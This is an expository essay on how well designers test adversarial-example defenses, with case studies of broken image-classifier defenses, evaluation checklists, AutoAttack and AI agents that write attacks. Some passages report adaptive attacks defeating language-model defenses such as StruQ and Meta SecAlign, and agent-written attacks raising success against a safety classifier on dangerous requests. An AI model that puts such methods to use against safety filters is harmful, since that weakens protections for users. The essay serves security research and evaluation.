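In five of the seven rows, the later attack stayed within the limit the authors had set for their own tests. So for most of these defenses, the authors had searched the region containing the adversarial examples but did not find them. The two detectors are harder to judge because the attackers minimized an $L_2$ distance instead of working within a fixed limit.

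Tramèr's 2017 team and Buckman's team each built an adaptive attack, but this didn't ensure that they judged their defenses correctly. Tramèr's random-step attack worked on the team's own networks, so they reported the weakness and limited their main claim to black-box attackers. Buckman's LS-PGA mostly failed, and the team mistook that failure for robustness.

Goodfellow worked on three of the seven defenses. His teams learned from earlier breaks, but their new defenses failed for other reasons. Transfer attacks had exposed the weakness of distillation, so the thermometer encoding team tested its defense with one. Athalye's team then broke thermometer encoding with a better iterative attack, so Goodfellow and his co-authors tested logit pairing with PGD, but they ran it for only ten steps.

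### Nine defenses from one conference

Attack researchers designed all seven defenses, so these cases can't show whether other researchers tested any better. Athalye and colleagues studied the nine ICLR 2018 papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, a group that wasn't chosen based on who wrote the papers.

Two of the nine defenses share an author with an earlier attack in the study's bibliography. Goodfellow co-wrote thermometer encoding, and Dawn Song, who had helped break feature squeezing in 2017, co-wrote a detector with Xingjun Ma and others. Mądry's team also published a well-known attack, but in the same paper as its defense. The true number of defenses by people with earlier attack experience is probably higher, since a bibliography covers only part of anyone's work.

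Ma and Song's detector measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbors are distributed, which differed between ordinary images and the team's own adversarial examples. The team told Athalye that they hadn't meant it as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade. To check, they had built an adaptive attack that could change an image without limit, and it never succeeded. An attacker with no limit can always replace the image, so a 0% success rate means the attack's search got stuck. Athalye's team ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier misread with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the examples as harmless, almost the same share as for ordinary images.

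Several other teams made less effort. The stochastic activation pruning team, whose defense randomly switches off neurons, tested it only against a single-step gradient attack. Xie's team, whose defense randomly resizes and pads images, tested it against attacks on a small fixed set of resizings and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye's team ran the broader attack and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The PixelDefend team, whose defense cleans images with a generative model, also ruled out an attack on the whole system, because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye's team used BPDA to get around both problems and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%.

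Known attack authors seem to have tested their defenses more thoroughly than many of their peers did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that one third of the defenses in the 2018 group had adaptive tests. Both defenses with a known attack author had such a test, but both relied on obfuscated gradients and were completely broken. Of the other seven, four were completely broken and one partly. With seven of the nine at least partly broken, two picked at random would both be broken 58% of the time.

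### Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020

By 2020, nearly every new defense came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether those tests were good enough. They picked thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas from three leading machine learning conferences, and reported the result for every one. They got past all thirteen. The teams behind twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the findings.

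Six of the thirteen defenses had an author who had already published an attack, judging by the bibliographies of the 2018 and 2020 studies. In the table, "yes" means that Tramèr's team describes an attack the authors built or modified to test their own defense, and "no" means that the team found no such analysis. The rest are unclear.

| Defense | Known attack author | Authors' own adaptive attack | Result of the new attack |
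|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensemble | Pang, Zhu | Unclear | Accuracy fell from 48% to 0% |
| New training loss | Pang, Zhu | No | Accuracy fell from 24% to under 0.5% |
| Mixing inputs with other images | Pang, Zhu | Yes | Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% without the defense |
| Error-correcting codes | Swami | Unclear | Accuracy fell from 57% to under 5% |
| Generative classifier | Yash Sharma | Unclear | The attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10 |
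| Detector for speech recognition | Pin-Yu Chen, Song | Yes | The change needed rose only from 41 to 46 units |
| Discontinuous activation function | None found | Unclear | Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16% |
| Noise test on the logits | None found | Yes | Detection fell from 71% to 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | None found | No | 14.8 changed pixels were enough, compared with 15 without the defense |
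| Mixed-precision ensemble | None found | No | Accuracy fell to 1.5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | None found | Yes | Accuracy fell from 50% to 32% |
| Ensemble of adversarially trained detectors | None found | Yes | Accuracy fell from 55% to 37% |
| Detector combining noise and distance | None found | Yes | Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 |

By this count, two of the six defenses with a known attack author had a clearly described adaptive attack, compared with four of the other seven. The gap could easily disappear if the unclear cases were resolved, but nothing here suggests that attack authors tested their defenses better.

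The evaluations that Tramèr's team praised most came from two teams with no known attack author. Tramèr's team called ME-Net's tests fairly thorough and wrote that the inventors of the detector ensemble "seemed to have done everything right". The detector ensemble's test still contained a subtle mistake. A successful attack has to fool a classifier and then the one detector assigned to the class that the classifier outputs. The attack used in the original test tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wasted part of the budget. Aiming at one class at a time was enough to lower accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version of the defense and from 30% to 11% in another.

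Pang and Zhu's team tested its ensemble with the basic iterative method, PGD and the team's own momentum attack, which are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. Each attack took ten steps of one tenth of the perturbation budget, which left even less room for correcting a mistake than Kannan's team had allowed in its tests of logit pairing the year before. When Tramèr's team tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and adding three random restarts reduced it to 7%. Finally, they used a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network misclassifies and moves it along the boundary between classes toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

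Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami designed the error-correcting defense. Swami had helped invent the saliency-map attack and defensive distillation. The defense trains several yes-or-no classifiers, each on a different random split of the classes, and picks the class whose expected answers best match the classifiers' answers. Its code applied exponentials and logarithms one after another, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Distillation had failed for a related numerical reason. Tramèr's team removed the unnecessary operations and used Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, which reduced accuracy under attack from 57% to under 20%. Restarting the attack and targeting each wrong class in turn reduced it to below 5%.

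Verma and Swami's own results gave reason to doubt their evaluation. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, but an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same flat gray, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They instead took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as "crucial evidence" that the defense didn't mask gradients. A name on two papers doesn't show who ran the tests, though, and Swami may have had little to do with them.

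### Why these counts don't give a failure rate

All thirteen defenses in the 2020 group failed to some degree, so that group can't show whether attack experience affects the chance of failure. Only two defenses in the 2018 group survived, and the comparison would change again if a fuller search of the teams' publications changed which teams counted as having attack experience.

Uneven attention is another problem. The security expert Bruce Schneier (1998) observed in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that cryptographers tend to study ciphers by respected cryptographers or ones whose breaks they can publish. If attack researchers do the same, they will find more flaws in famous people's defenses even if those defenses are no worse, and some obscure defenses may remain unbroken only because nobody has attacked them.

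Authors also choose which problem to work on and how much to claim. Athalye's team left out two defenses with proofs, as well as ensemble adversarial training, because its designers claimed only black-box security. These exclusions made sense for the team's purpose, but they remove the cases in which authors were cautious. A count of broken white-box defenses will therefore make any group of researchers look more careless than it was.

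### The defense that held

Mądry's adversarial training is the best evidence that people who build attacks can test their own defenses. His team introduced PGD and a defense based on it in the same paper. Athalye's team ran strong attacks on the defense and measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what Mądry's team had reported.

The min-max formula explains why the attack and the defense belong together. Its inner part asks for the worst change within the budget, which nobody can find exactly for a deep network, so training has to approximate it. For each batch of images, training runs several steps of PGD to find a harmful change $\delta^*$, then updates the weights $\theta$ at that point:

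$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose an attacker can change an image in three ways, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. If PGD finds the change with a loss of 3.0, the update lowers that loss, and another change may become the worst in the next round. If PGD finds only the change with a loss of 0.5, training lowers that loss and may leave the loss of 3.0 unchanged. The network then looks robust in any test that uses the same attack.

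A weak attack therefore damages the defense as well as the test, as it did with thermometer encoding and three defenses in the 2020 group. An adversarially trained network with the discontinuous activation function fell to 0.16% accuracy under attack. ME-Net with adversarial training ended at 32%, while the same architecture reached over 40% without ME-Net. The detector ensemble's 37% was also below ordinary adversarial training.

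Cascade adversarial training, the other defense whose claims held up in 2018, makes iterative adversarial examples on one network and trains a second network on them. Its inventors tested it with Carlini and Wagner's attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Athalye's team measured 15%. The claim held up because the inventors had measured the defense honestly, but the defense gave little protection. Mądry's method gives over 70% accuracy at the same budget.

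Mądry's team had no recognized attack before this paper, so they don't fit the definition of attack authors used here. But they had a strong attack while they were building the defense and ran it with many restarts. Their evaluation also covered all the warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye's team later listed. This suggests that skill at attacking helps with testing, but not that a past record of attacks adds to it.

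Later attacks weakened some results for this family of defenses but did not overturn them. In 2018, Mosbach's team used many restarts to lower the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with a weaker version of Mądry's method by about 7 percentage points. Two years later, Tramèr's team still used adversarial training as the standard of comparison for the defenses they broke.

The limits of adversarial training have also lasted. In 2018 Athalye's team noted that it was hard to scale to ImageNet and that training on $L_\infty$ changes gave only limited protection against changes measured by other distances. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly reports that adversarial training is still robust in tests but scales poorly with model size, doesn't carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The record is worse for language models, since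 adaptive attacks got past StruQ and other defenses that train on known attacks.

### When a proof replaces the test

Some defenses don't depend on anyone's skill at testing. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) distinguish testing from verification. An engineer whose tests find 50 failing inputs knows that at least 50 inputs fail, but security requires knowing that at most 50 do, which no amount of testing can establish.

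Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes a vote. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every color value. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, then no change with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make it lose. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $p$ must be above one half. The reason is that moving the image only moves the cloud of noisy copies, and after a short move the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. After a move of length $d$, the winning class keeps a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote share of 97.7%, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2. A change of length 0.25 can lower the share to 84% at worst, and a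 change has to reach 0.5 before it can lower the share to one half.

The argument requires no assumption about the network or the attack. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability, at a level the defender chooses.

Carlini, Tramèr, Zico Kolter and three co-authors used this technique in 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They removed most of the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. This gave a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet for changes up to an $L_2$ length of 0.5. That limit is small, since a change of that length spread evenly over a 256-by-256-pixel color image would move each color value by less than a third of one level out of 255. The 71% is a lower bound, so a stronger attack within the limit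 can't reduce it.

When a defense comes with a proof of robustness, it hardly matters how hard its designers tried to break it or whether they had broken other defenses before. The remaining questions are whether the proof is correct, whether the code follows it, and whether the guarantee covers what real attackers do. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot warned in 2018 that a defender might prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input, and an attacker might then find a larger change that still shouldn't alter the class.

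The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" as one that broke certified defenses. The attack alters an image by more than the certified distance but keeps it natural-looking, and the defense can then issue a certificate for the wrong class. The theorem behind the certificate still holds because it never covered changes that large, but a user who takes the certificate as proof that the answer is correct would be misled.

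### The case for having broken things first

The best-known argument for attack experience comes from cryptography. In his 1998 newsletter, Schneier told amateurs to break existing ciphers and publish the breaks before designing their own. He drew partly on his work on Twofish, a cipher his team had entered in a US government competition. He thought anyone could have come up with a similar design, and that Twofish's strength came from the analysis. His team spent over 1,000 hours attacking it, including simplified versions and variants, and he believed they couldn't have done this if they hadn't all broken many other ciphers.

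Schneier also wanted designers to show why a new cipher resists each major attack in the literature, and he expected this to take months. Papernot's team would not have met this requirement in 2015, because they tested distillation with one attack and left out two older ones. Kannan's team spent days training a network with logit pairing but ran only short attacks on it.

The attack researchers' experience also differed from the kind Schneier had in mind. He meant people who had broken ciphers, which are themselves defenses. The fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack were first used against undefended networks. When Papernot's team proposed distillation, their published attack had not yet defeated a defense.

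The record is a little better, but still mixed, among researchers who had already broken a defense. Tramèr's team broke Kurakin's single-step adversarial training and then proposed an improvement with carefully limited claims. Carlini and Tramèr had broken dozens of defenses between them before they co-wrote a paper on one with a proof. But Goodfellow had helped show in 2016 that a substitute network defeats distillation, and he later worked on both thermometer encoding and logit pairing.

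David Wagner's record is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with Schneier's view. He helped design the Twofish cipher and later helped break defensive distillation, ten detectors and thermometer encoding. Few people have more experience of breaking both ciphers and machine learning defenses. Yet StruQ, a defense for language models that he helped design, failed against adaptive attacks in every case that Nasr's team tried.

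These cases refute the idea that someone with a record of attacks has probably tested a new defense well enough. They are compatible with Schneier's advice, because he claimed only that good design requires experience.

### Why a skilled attacker can still miss a flaw

Schneier himself supplied the main counterargument, which is that anyone, from the best cryptographers to "the most clueless amateur", can easily design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. His 2011 post *Schneier's Law* quotes Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct an unbreakable cipher. Schneier thought the mistake was to treat one's own failure to break a system as evidence that it is secure.

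He also concluded that experience still matters. Because everyone can build something they can't break, how strongly a failed attack supports a defense depends on who attempted it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new defenses works, a novice finds the flaw in a bad one 20% of the time, and an expert finds it 80% of the time. If the novice's attack fails, the chance that the defense works rises from 10% to about 12%. If the expert's attack fails, it rises to about 36%, which is much stronger evidence but still leaves the defense more likely to be bad than good.

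In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot offered a different explanation, that defenders have the harder task. An attacker needs one input that fools the model, while a defender has to make the model behave well on every possible input. Researchers also lack good theoretical tools for describing adversarial examples, which are solutions to complicated optimization problems, so they can rarely argue that a defense rules them out. Goodfellow and Papernot compared defending a model to whack-a-mole, because a defense closes some weaknesses and leaves others open. They contrasted this with cryptography, where the defender seems to have the advantage, and suggested looking for formal guarantees like those of differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data.

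This is a good explanation of why so many defenses fail, but it doesn't explain why their authors didn't notice. Someone testing a defense is doing the attacker's job and needs to find only one attack that works. Attack researchers should be better at this than other people. The missed attacks weren't always difficult, either. Engstrom's team badly weakened logit pairing by running the defense authors' own attack code for 100 steps.

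Knowing about a weakness isn't enough to avoid it. In the essay, Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a model that hides its gradient, for example by reporting only the most likely class, still misclassifies the same images. They admit that distillation and adversarial training had both masked gradients by accident. Within a year, Goodfellow co-authored a paper on thermometer encoding, a defense whose robustness came from masked gradients.

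Researchers' reliance on their own attacks explains more of the failures. Papernot's team tested distillation with their saliency-map attack, and Buckman's team used LS-PGA for both training and testing. Pang and Zhu tested with three nearly identical attacks, including their own momentum attack. Researchers know their own attacks well and have working code for them, so they may use them first. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot acknowledged the danger in 2018, writing that high accuracy under attack can mean either that the defense works or that the researcher's implementation of the attack was weak.

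Other people make this mistake too. The inventors of the detector combining noise and distance wrote their own version of PGD and left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. When a network is very confident, its gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than near a boundary between classes, so without the sign the attack barely changes the input. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another loss whose gradient varies less. Tramèr's team traced this gap to the missing sign. Testing a defense with one's own attack isn't always harmful. Mądry's team relied heavily on PGD, but it was a simple, general method that other researchers could easily run for longer.

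Testers may also be tempted to stop when an attack fails. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client who wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, then broke two repaired versions. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client was delighted. Schneier thought the client was in some ways worse off than before, because the cipher's flaws were now harder to find and he had a written analysis that made it look secure.

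Researchers have an incentive to test their own defenses weakly, because a failed attack supports the paper, while a successful one may leave them with nothing to publish. The number of attack steps they report doesn't show whether this incentive influenced them, and some teams clearly resisted it. Xu's team attacked its own randomized version of feature squeezing, and Papernot and McDaniel reported the attack that partly succeeded against their redesigned distillation.

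Still, several people found serious flaws in their own defenses after publication. Papernot's team defeated distillation with a substitute network months after presenting it. Kurakin and Goodfellow lowered the accuracy of their ensemble-trained network while testing logit pairing, its intended successor. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ and then helped break it as part of a team whose goal was to break defenses. They already had most or all of the necessary skill when they designed the defenses, so they probably found the flaws later because their goals had changed.

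## What protects a defense from weak testing, if expertise does not?

People who can find a flaw may not look hard until they want to find it. A useful safeguard therefore has to work even when the designer hopes the attack will fail. Researchers have tried several kinds of safeguard since 2016, from checklists to AI agents that write attacks.

### Five symptoms of masked gradients

When Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding in February 2018, they also listed five symptoms of masked gradients, each a result that shouldn't occur if the attacks are working properly.

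One symptom of gradient masking is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one. Checking for this would probably have missed the problem in both defensive distillation and thermometer encoding. Distillation makes many gradients round to zero, and the encoding is flat between thresholds, so neither defense gives FGSM or PGD a useful direction. Both attacks fail, so the check finds no gap between them.

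Another symptom in both defenses is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. Examples made on substitute networks fooled distilled networks that had resisted white-box FGSM, and transferred examples did more damage to thermometer encoding than the team's own white-box attack. Before the thermometer encoding paper came out, Goodfellow (2017) had reported in a set of workshop slides, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, large improvements against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but "only small improvement" against transferred examples. He listed this as a caveat about the defense, but it was also a reason to doubt the white-box figures.

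An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and a larger budget should raise the success rate. Checking either would probably have exposed the problem with distillation. FGSM doesn't move a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero, so it fails at any budget on images where the whole gradient has vanished. Papernot and McDaniel reported a success rate below 1.5% at a budget of 0.3. At a budget of 1.0 they would probably have seen many of the same failures, even though an attacker with that budget can replace the entire digit. The result of these checks is harder to guess for thermometer encoding, because LS-PGA does follow a gradient. Athalye's team cited only the transfer result as evidence of gradient masking there.

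The remaining symptom is that random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Sampling would probably have found few in either case, because the effects of random noise on thousands of input values mostly cancel out.

A transfer test was the most informative check for both defenses. The thermometer team had run one, but a checklist of such tests works only if the person using it is willing to believe a bad result.

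The symptoms can also be absent when a defense is weak. Gomes tried them on published defenses and called them "quite crude tools". The defense Feature Scatter kept 71.5% accuracy under FGSM and 67.5% under PGD, so the iterative attack did better, as expected. A black-box attack left accuracy at 67.0%, almost the same as PGD, and an unlimited attack reduced it to 0%. Yet a stronger set of attacks cut accuracy to 39%. The best hint of weakness was that doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, compared with 28 points for one of the sounder defenses. The symptoms can also be false alarms, as when the black-box attack beat PGD by 2 points on one of Gomes's ordinary adversarially trained networks.

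### A shared library and a lecture

A designer's attack can also fail because of a programming mistake. Goodfellow and Papernot created CleverHans, a free library of attack code, partly to deal with this. Its contributors included Carlini, Kurakin, McDaniel and Aurko Roy of the thermometer encoding team. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) argued that if everyone used the same code, a high benchmark score would be a sure sign of robustness.

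That promise was too strong. Shared code would have helped the team that later left the sign step out of its own version of PGD. But researchers still have to decide which attack to use, how many steps to run and how to adapt the attack to a new defense. A correct copy of FGSM still fails on a distilled network. By 2018 the library also contained Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needs no modification to break distillation, but a researcher had to choose to run it. The report's sample sentence for describing a benchmark result mentions only FGSM, with an accuracy of 97.9%. Anyone who followed that example would have reported a result that was reproducible but almost worthless as evidence of robustness.

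In his 2018 keynote, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow said that a defender who moves second can train on the attack and usually wins, but one who moves first faces an attacker who can adapt. He thought this was the main reason the problem remained unsolved. He called attacks within a fixed distance a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from real security. He recommended that researchers study other kinds of attack, messier real problems, tasks other than vision and new kinds of proof.

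This is good advice about choosing problems, but it would not have caught the flaws in the earlier defenses, as the lecture itself shows. Goodfellow cited distillation and its break as an example of success that turned out to be illusory. He then presented adversarial logit pairing, his own team's defense, as the state of the art, about a month before Engstrom's team broke a released version. He also named logit squeezing among the most promising indirect methods, but by October Mosbach's team had shown that it gave almost no protection.

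The lecture also contains a calculation that shows what a weak test can cost. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary images by $c$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $g$ points. It is worth using only if the share of images that come from attackers is above

$$s = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Goodfellow put this threshold at about 7.1% for logit pairing on ImageNet. For example, a defense with $c = 2$ and $g = 27$ is worth using once 7% of the images are adversarial. If a better attack reduces $g$ to 0.6, the threshold rises to 77%, and hardly anyone should use the defense. Goodfellow warned that a smarter attack could change the trade-off.

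### The 2019 guide

In February 2019, attackers and defense designers wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* together. Carlini and Athalye had broken many defenses. Papernot, Goodfellow and Kurakin had designed defenses that others broke, and Mądry had designed one that held up. Carlini and colleagues included each item on their checklist because it would have revealed flaws in defenses they knew had been broken, and several items match cases described earlier.

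| Advice in the guide | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps and check that the attack does no better | Logit pairing, which its designers tested with at most ten steps |
| Don't test only with the attack used in training | Thermometer encoding, whose designers used LS-PGA for both |
| Attack a similar model and transfer the results | Defensive distillation |
| Use attacks that really differ | Pang and Zhu's ensemble, which they tested with three near-copies |
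| Check that accuracy falls to chance at very large budgets | Error-correcting codes, with nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 |
| Release the exact model tested | Logit pairing, where Engstrom's team could attack only a different network |

According to the guide, a white-box attack with a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally needs up to 100 or 1,000 steps of one level each. Carlini and colleagues saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

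They also recommended trying any new attack on models already known to be weak. This was hard to do with LS-PGA because it worked only on encoded networks, and nobody had broken one yet. Buckman's team would have had to build a deliberately weak encoded network, which the guide also suggests.

Another requirement concerns how to combine attacks. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools images 4 to 8. Each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both fools eight images and leaves 20%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the worst result on each image:

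$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a\, c_a(x_i)$$

Here $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise.

The paper calls its list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and tells readers not to follow it blindly. According to the paper, some useless defenses would pass every item, while Mądry's defense, one of the strongest, didn't satisfy all of them.

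Later evidence supports their caution. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's team bypassed in 2020 had come with some adaptive test. Verma and Swami published their error-correcting defense later in 2019, although the guide had already explained that no model can beat chance at a perturbation budget of 0.5. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most language-model defenses no longer faced strong adaptive attacks, and that testing was in worse shape than it had been for images a decade earlier.

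Some designers now test their own defenses much harder. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) presents a defense for models that link images and text. It kept more than 99% accuracy under ordinary 100-step PGD. The designers then attacked the whole defense with BPDA, a method first developed to break other people's defenses, averaging over the defense's randomness. They reported that accuracy fell to 50.79% in one setting and 1.29% in another. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests ways of cleaning up the web pages that AI agents look at. In its tests, a similar attack cut the accuracy of a JPEG compression defense from 40.0% to 8.3%.

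Even so, a designer's adaptive attack can be badly tuned. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes an attack that tries to raise the classifier's loss without triggering a detector, with a weight $\beta$ on the detector term. The defense's accuracy was 39.6% at $\beta = 0$, 27.2% at 0.1, and 34.7% at 1. The designers recognized that the larger weight had weakened the attack. A finer search might find a more damaging weight between these values, so 27.2% is an upper bound on the defense's accuracy under this attack.

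### A test with no settings to choose

A standard test can take such choices away from the designer. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein put together AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a response to the 2019 guide. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

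1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, shortens them when the loss stops improving, and returns to the best image found so far.
2. The same search aimed at particular wrong classes, with a different loss.
3. A search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into another class.
4. A random search that alters square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients can't block it.

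The loss in the targeted search would have been useful against distillation. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_y$ is the correct class's logit, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the panda, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, this comes to −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the value at −0.53. The enlarged logits that defeated the earlier attacks on distillation would have had no effect on this loss.

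AutoAttack would also very likely have exposed logit pairing, because the designer doesn't choose the number of steps. It is less certain that it would have exposed thermometer encoding, which removes the gradient that three of the four attacks need, so only the random search would have worked normally.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to reevaluate more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 points, according to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods. AutoAttack then became the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's inventors described it as "user-independent", which the earlier remedies were not.

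For conventional models in the ranking, plain PGD now produces results similar to AutoAttack's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for ImageNet models at a budget of 4 levels. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. For Feature Scatter, the gap between AutoAttack and Gomes's PGD was 28.5 points.

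A fixed test such as AutoAttack can't adapt to the defense. Zhang's team showed that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere". Talluri lists other gaps. Defenses that clean images with a diffusion model looked robust until researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. A newer attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. A ranking based on a single distance also doesn't measure robustness to other kinds of change. When Talluri tested leading models on several kinds, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 points.

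Designers can also overfit a defense to a fixed test. AutoAttack's settings date from 2020, and a designer who keeps adjusting a defense until AutoAttack fails may end up with a robust model or with one that resists only AutoAttack's four attacks.

### Released code and outside teams

Outside testers don't share a designer's hope that a defense will work, but they need a working copy of it to test. When Athalye's team studied the 2018 conference defenses, complete source code was available for only four of the nine. According to the 2019 guide, the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. For the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues had access to code for all thirteen defenses and read it for ideas about how each might fail.

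Code can reveal mistakes that can't be found from a paper's description of the method. For example, Carlini wrote a 2024 paper about Sabre, a defense published that year. The *'adversarial examples' directory* on Gwern.net gives the paper's subtitle as "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre".

The shortage of outside testers is harder to fix. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that reevaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so the work brings little academic reward, and attack papers tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once and look for a common flaw. Most defenses never get an outside test, so a cheap automated attacker could be valuable even if it were worse than an expert.

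### AI agents that break defenses

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how close language models were to doing this job. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defenses with public code, but most still didn't run after several hours of effort. This left 46 papers with 51 implementations, including defensive distillation, thermometer encoding, feature squeezing and logit pairing. They added 24 tidied-up defenses from a self-study course by Carlini and Kurakin.

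In the benchmark, an agent gets a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to write a program that produces 1,000 altered images. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its original value. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge whether an attack is good.

The team guided its agents through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real defenses. It got 31 of the 51 implementations running in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a working single-step attack on 13, and succeeded with an iterative attack on 11, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

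The agents never found a way around gradients that pointed in a useless direction. They cut the accuracy of the discontinuous activation function in Tramèr's 2020 study from 85.0% to 2.0%, but could not get the error-correcting defense below 62.9%. They hardly affected "Ensemble everything everywhere", which still classified 83.7% of the images correctly. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

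By July 2025 the scores had risen. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, while their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invent algorithms for attacking language models instead of attacking one defense at a time. An agent reads 33 existing methods and their results, writes a new one, tests it and repeats, without human help. One such method succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, although the agent had developed it on other models and for a different task. The best existing automated method reached 82% after extensive tuning. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety,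 agents raised the success rate on dangerous requests from 48% to 80%.

The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning known attacks, and they depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. Claude Opus 4.6 brought the loss it was trying to minimize down to 0.12 with all 33 methods, but only to 2.12 with just one method and internet access.

### Would cheap attackers remove the designer's blind spot?

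There is a strong case that AI agents could prevent weak testing of image defenses. Many of the mistakes described earlier came from stopping too soon, trying only one attack or overlooking a known technique, and an agent can run for longer and try every method in a library. An agent also has no paper that depends on the defense surviving. In 2018, an agent that only recombined old attacks would probably have broken logit pairing. It might not have invented BPDA to break thermometer encoding, but BPDA is now in the library. *Claudini* proposes agent-written attacks as the minimum standard for testing any defense.

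The opposing view is that an attack by an agent is only a minimum test. If the agent fails to break the defense, the result is still only an upper bound on robustness. The designer also chooses the agent, its instructions and how long it runs, and decides whether to report the result.

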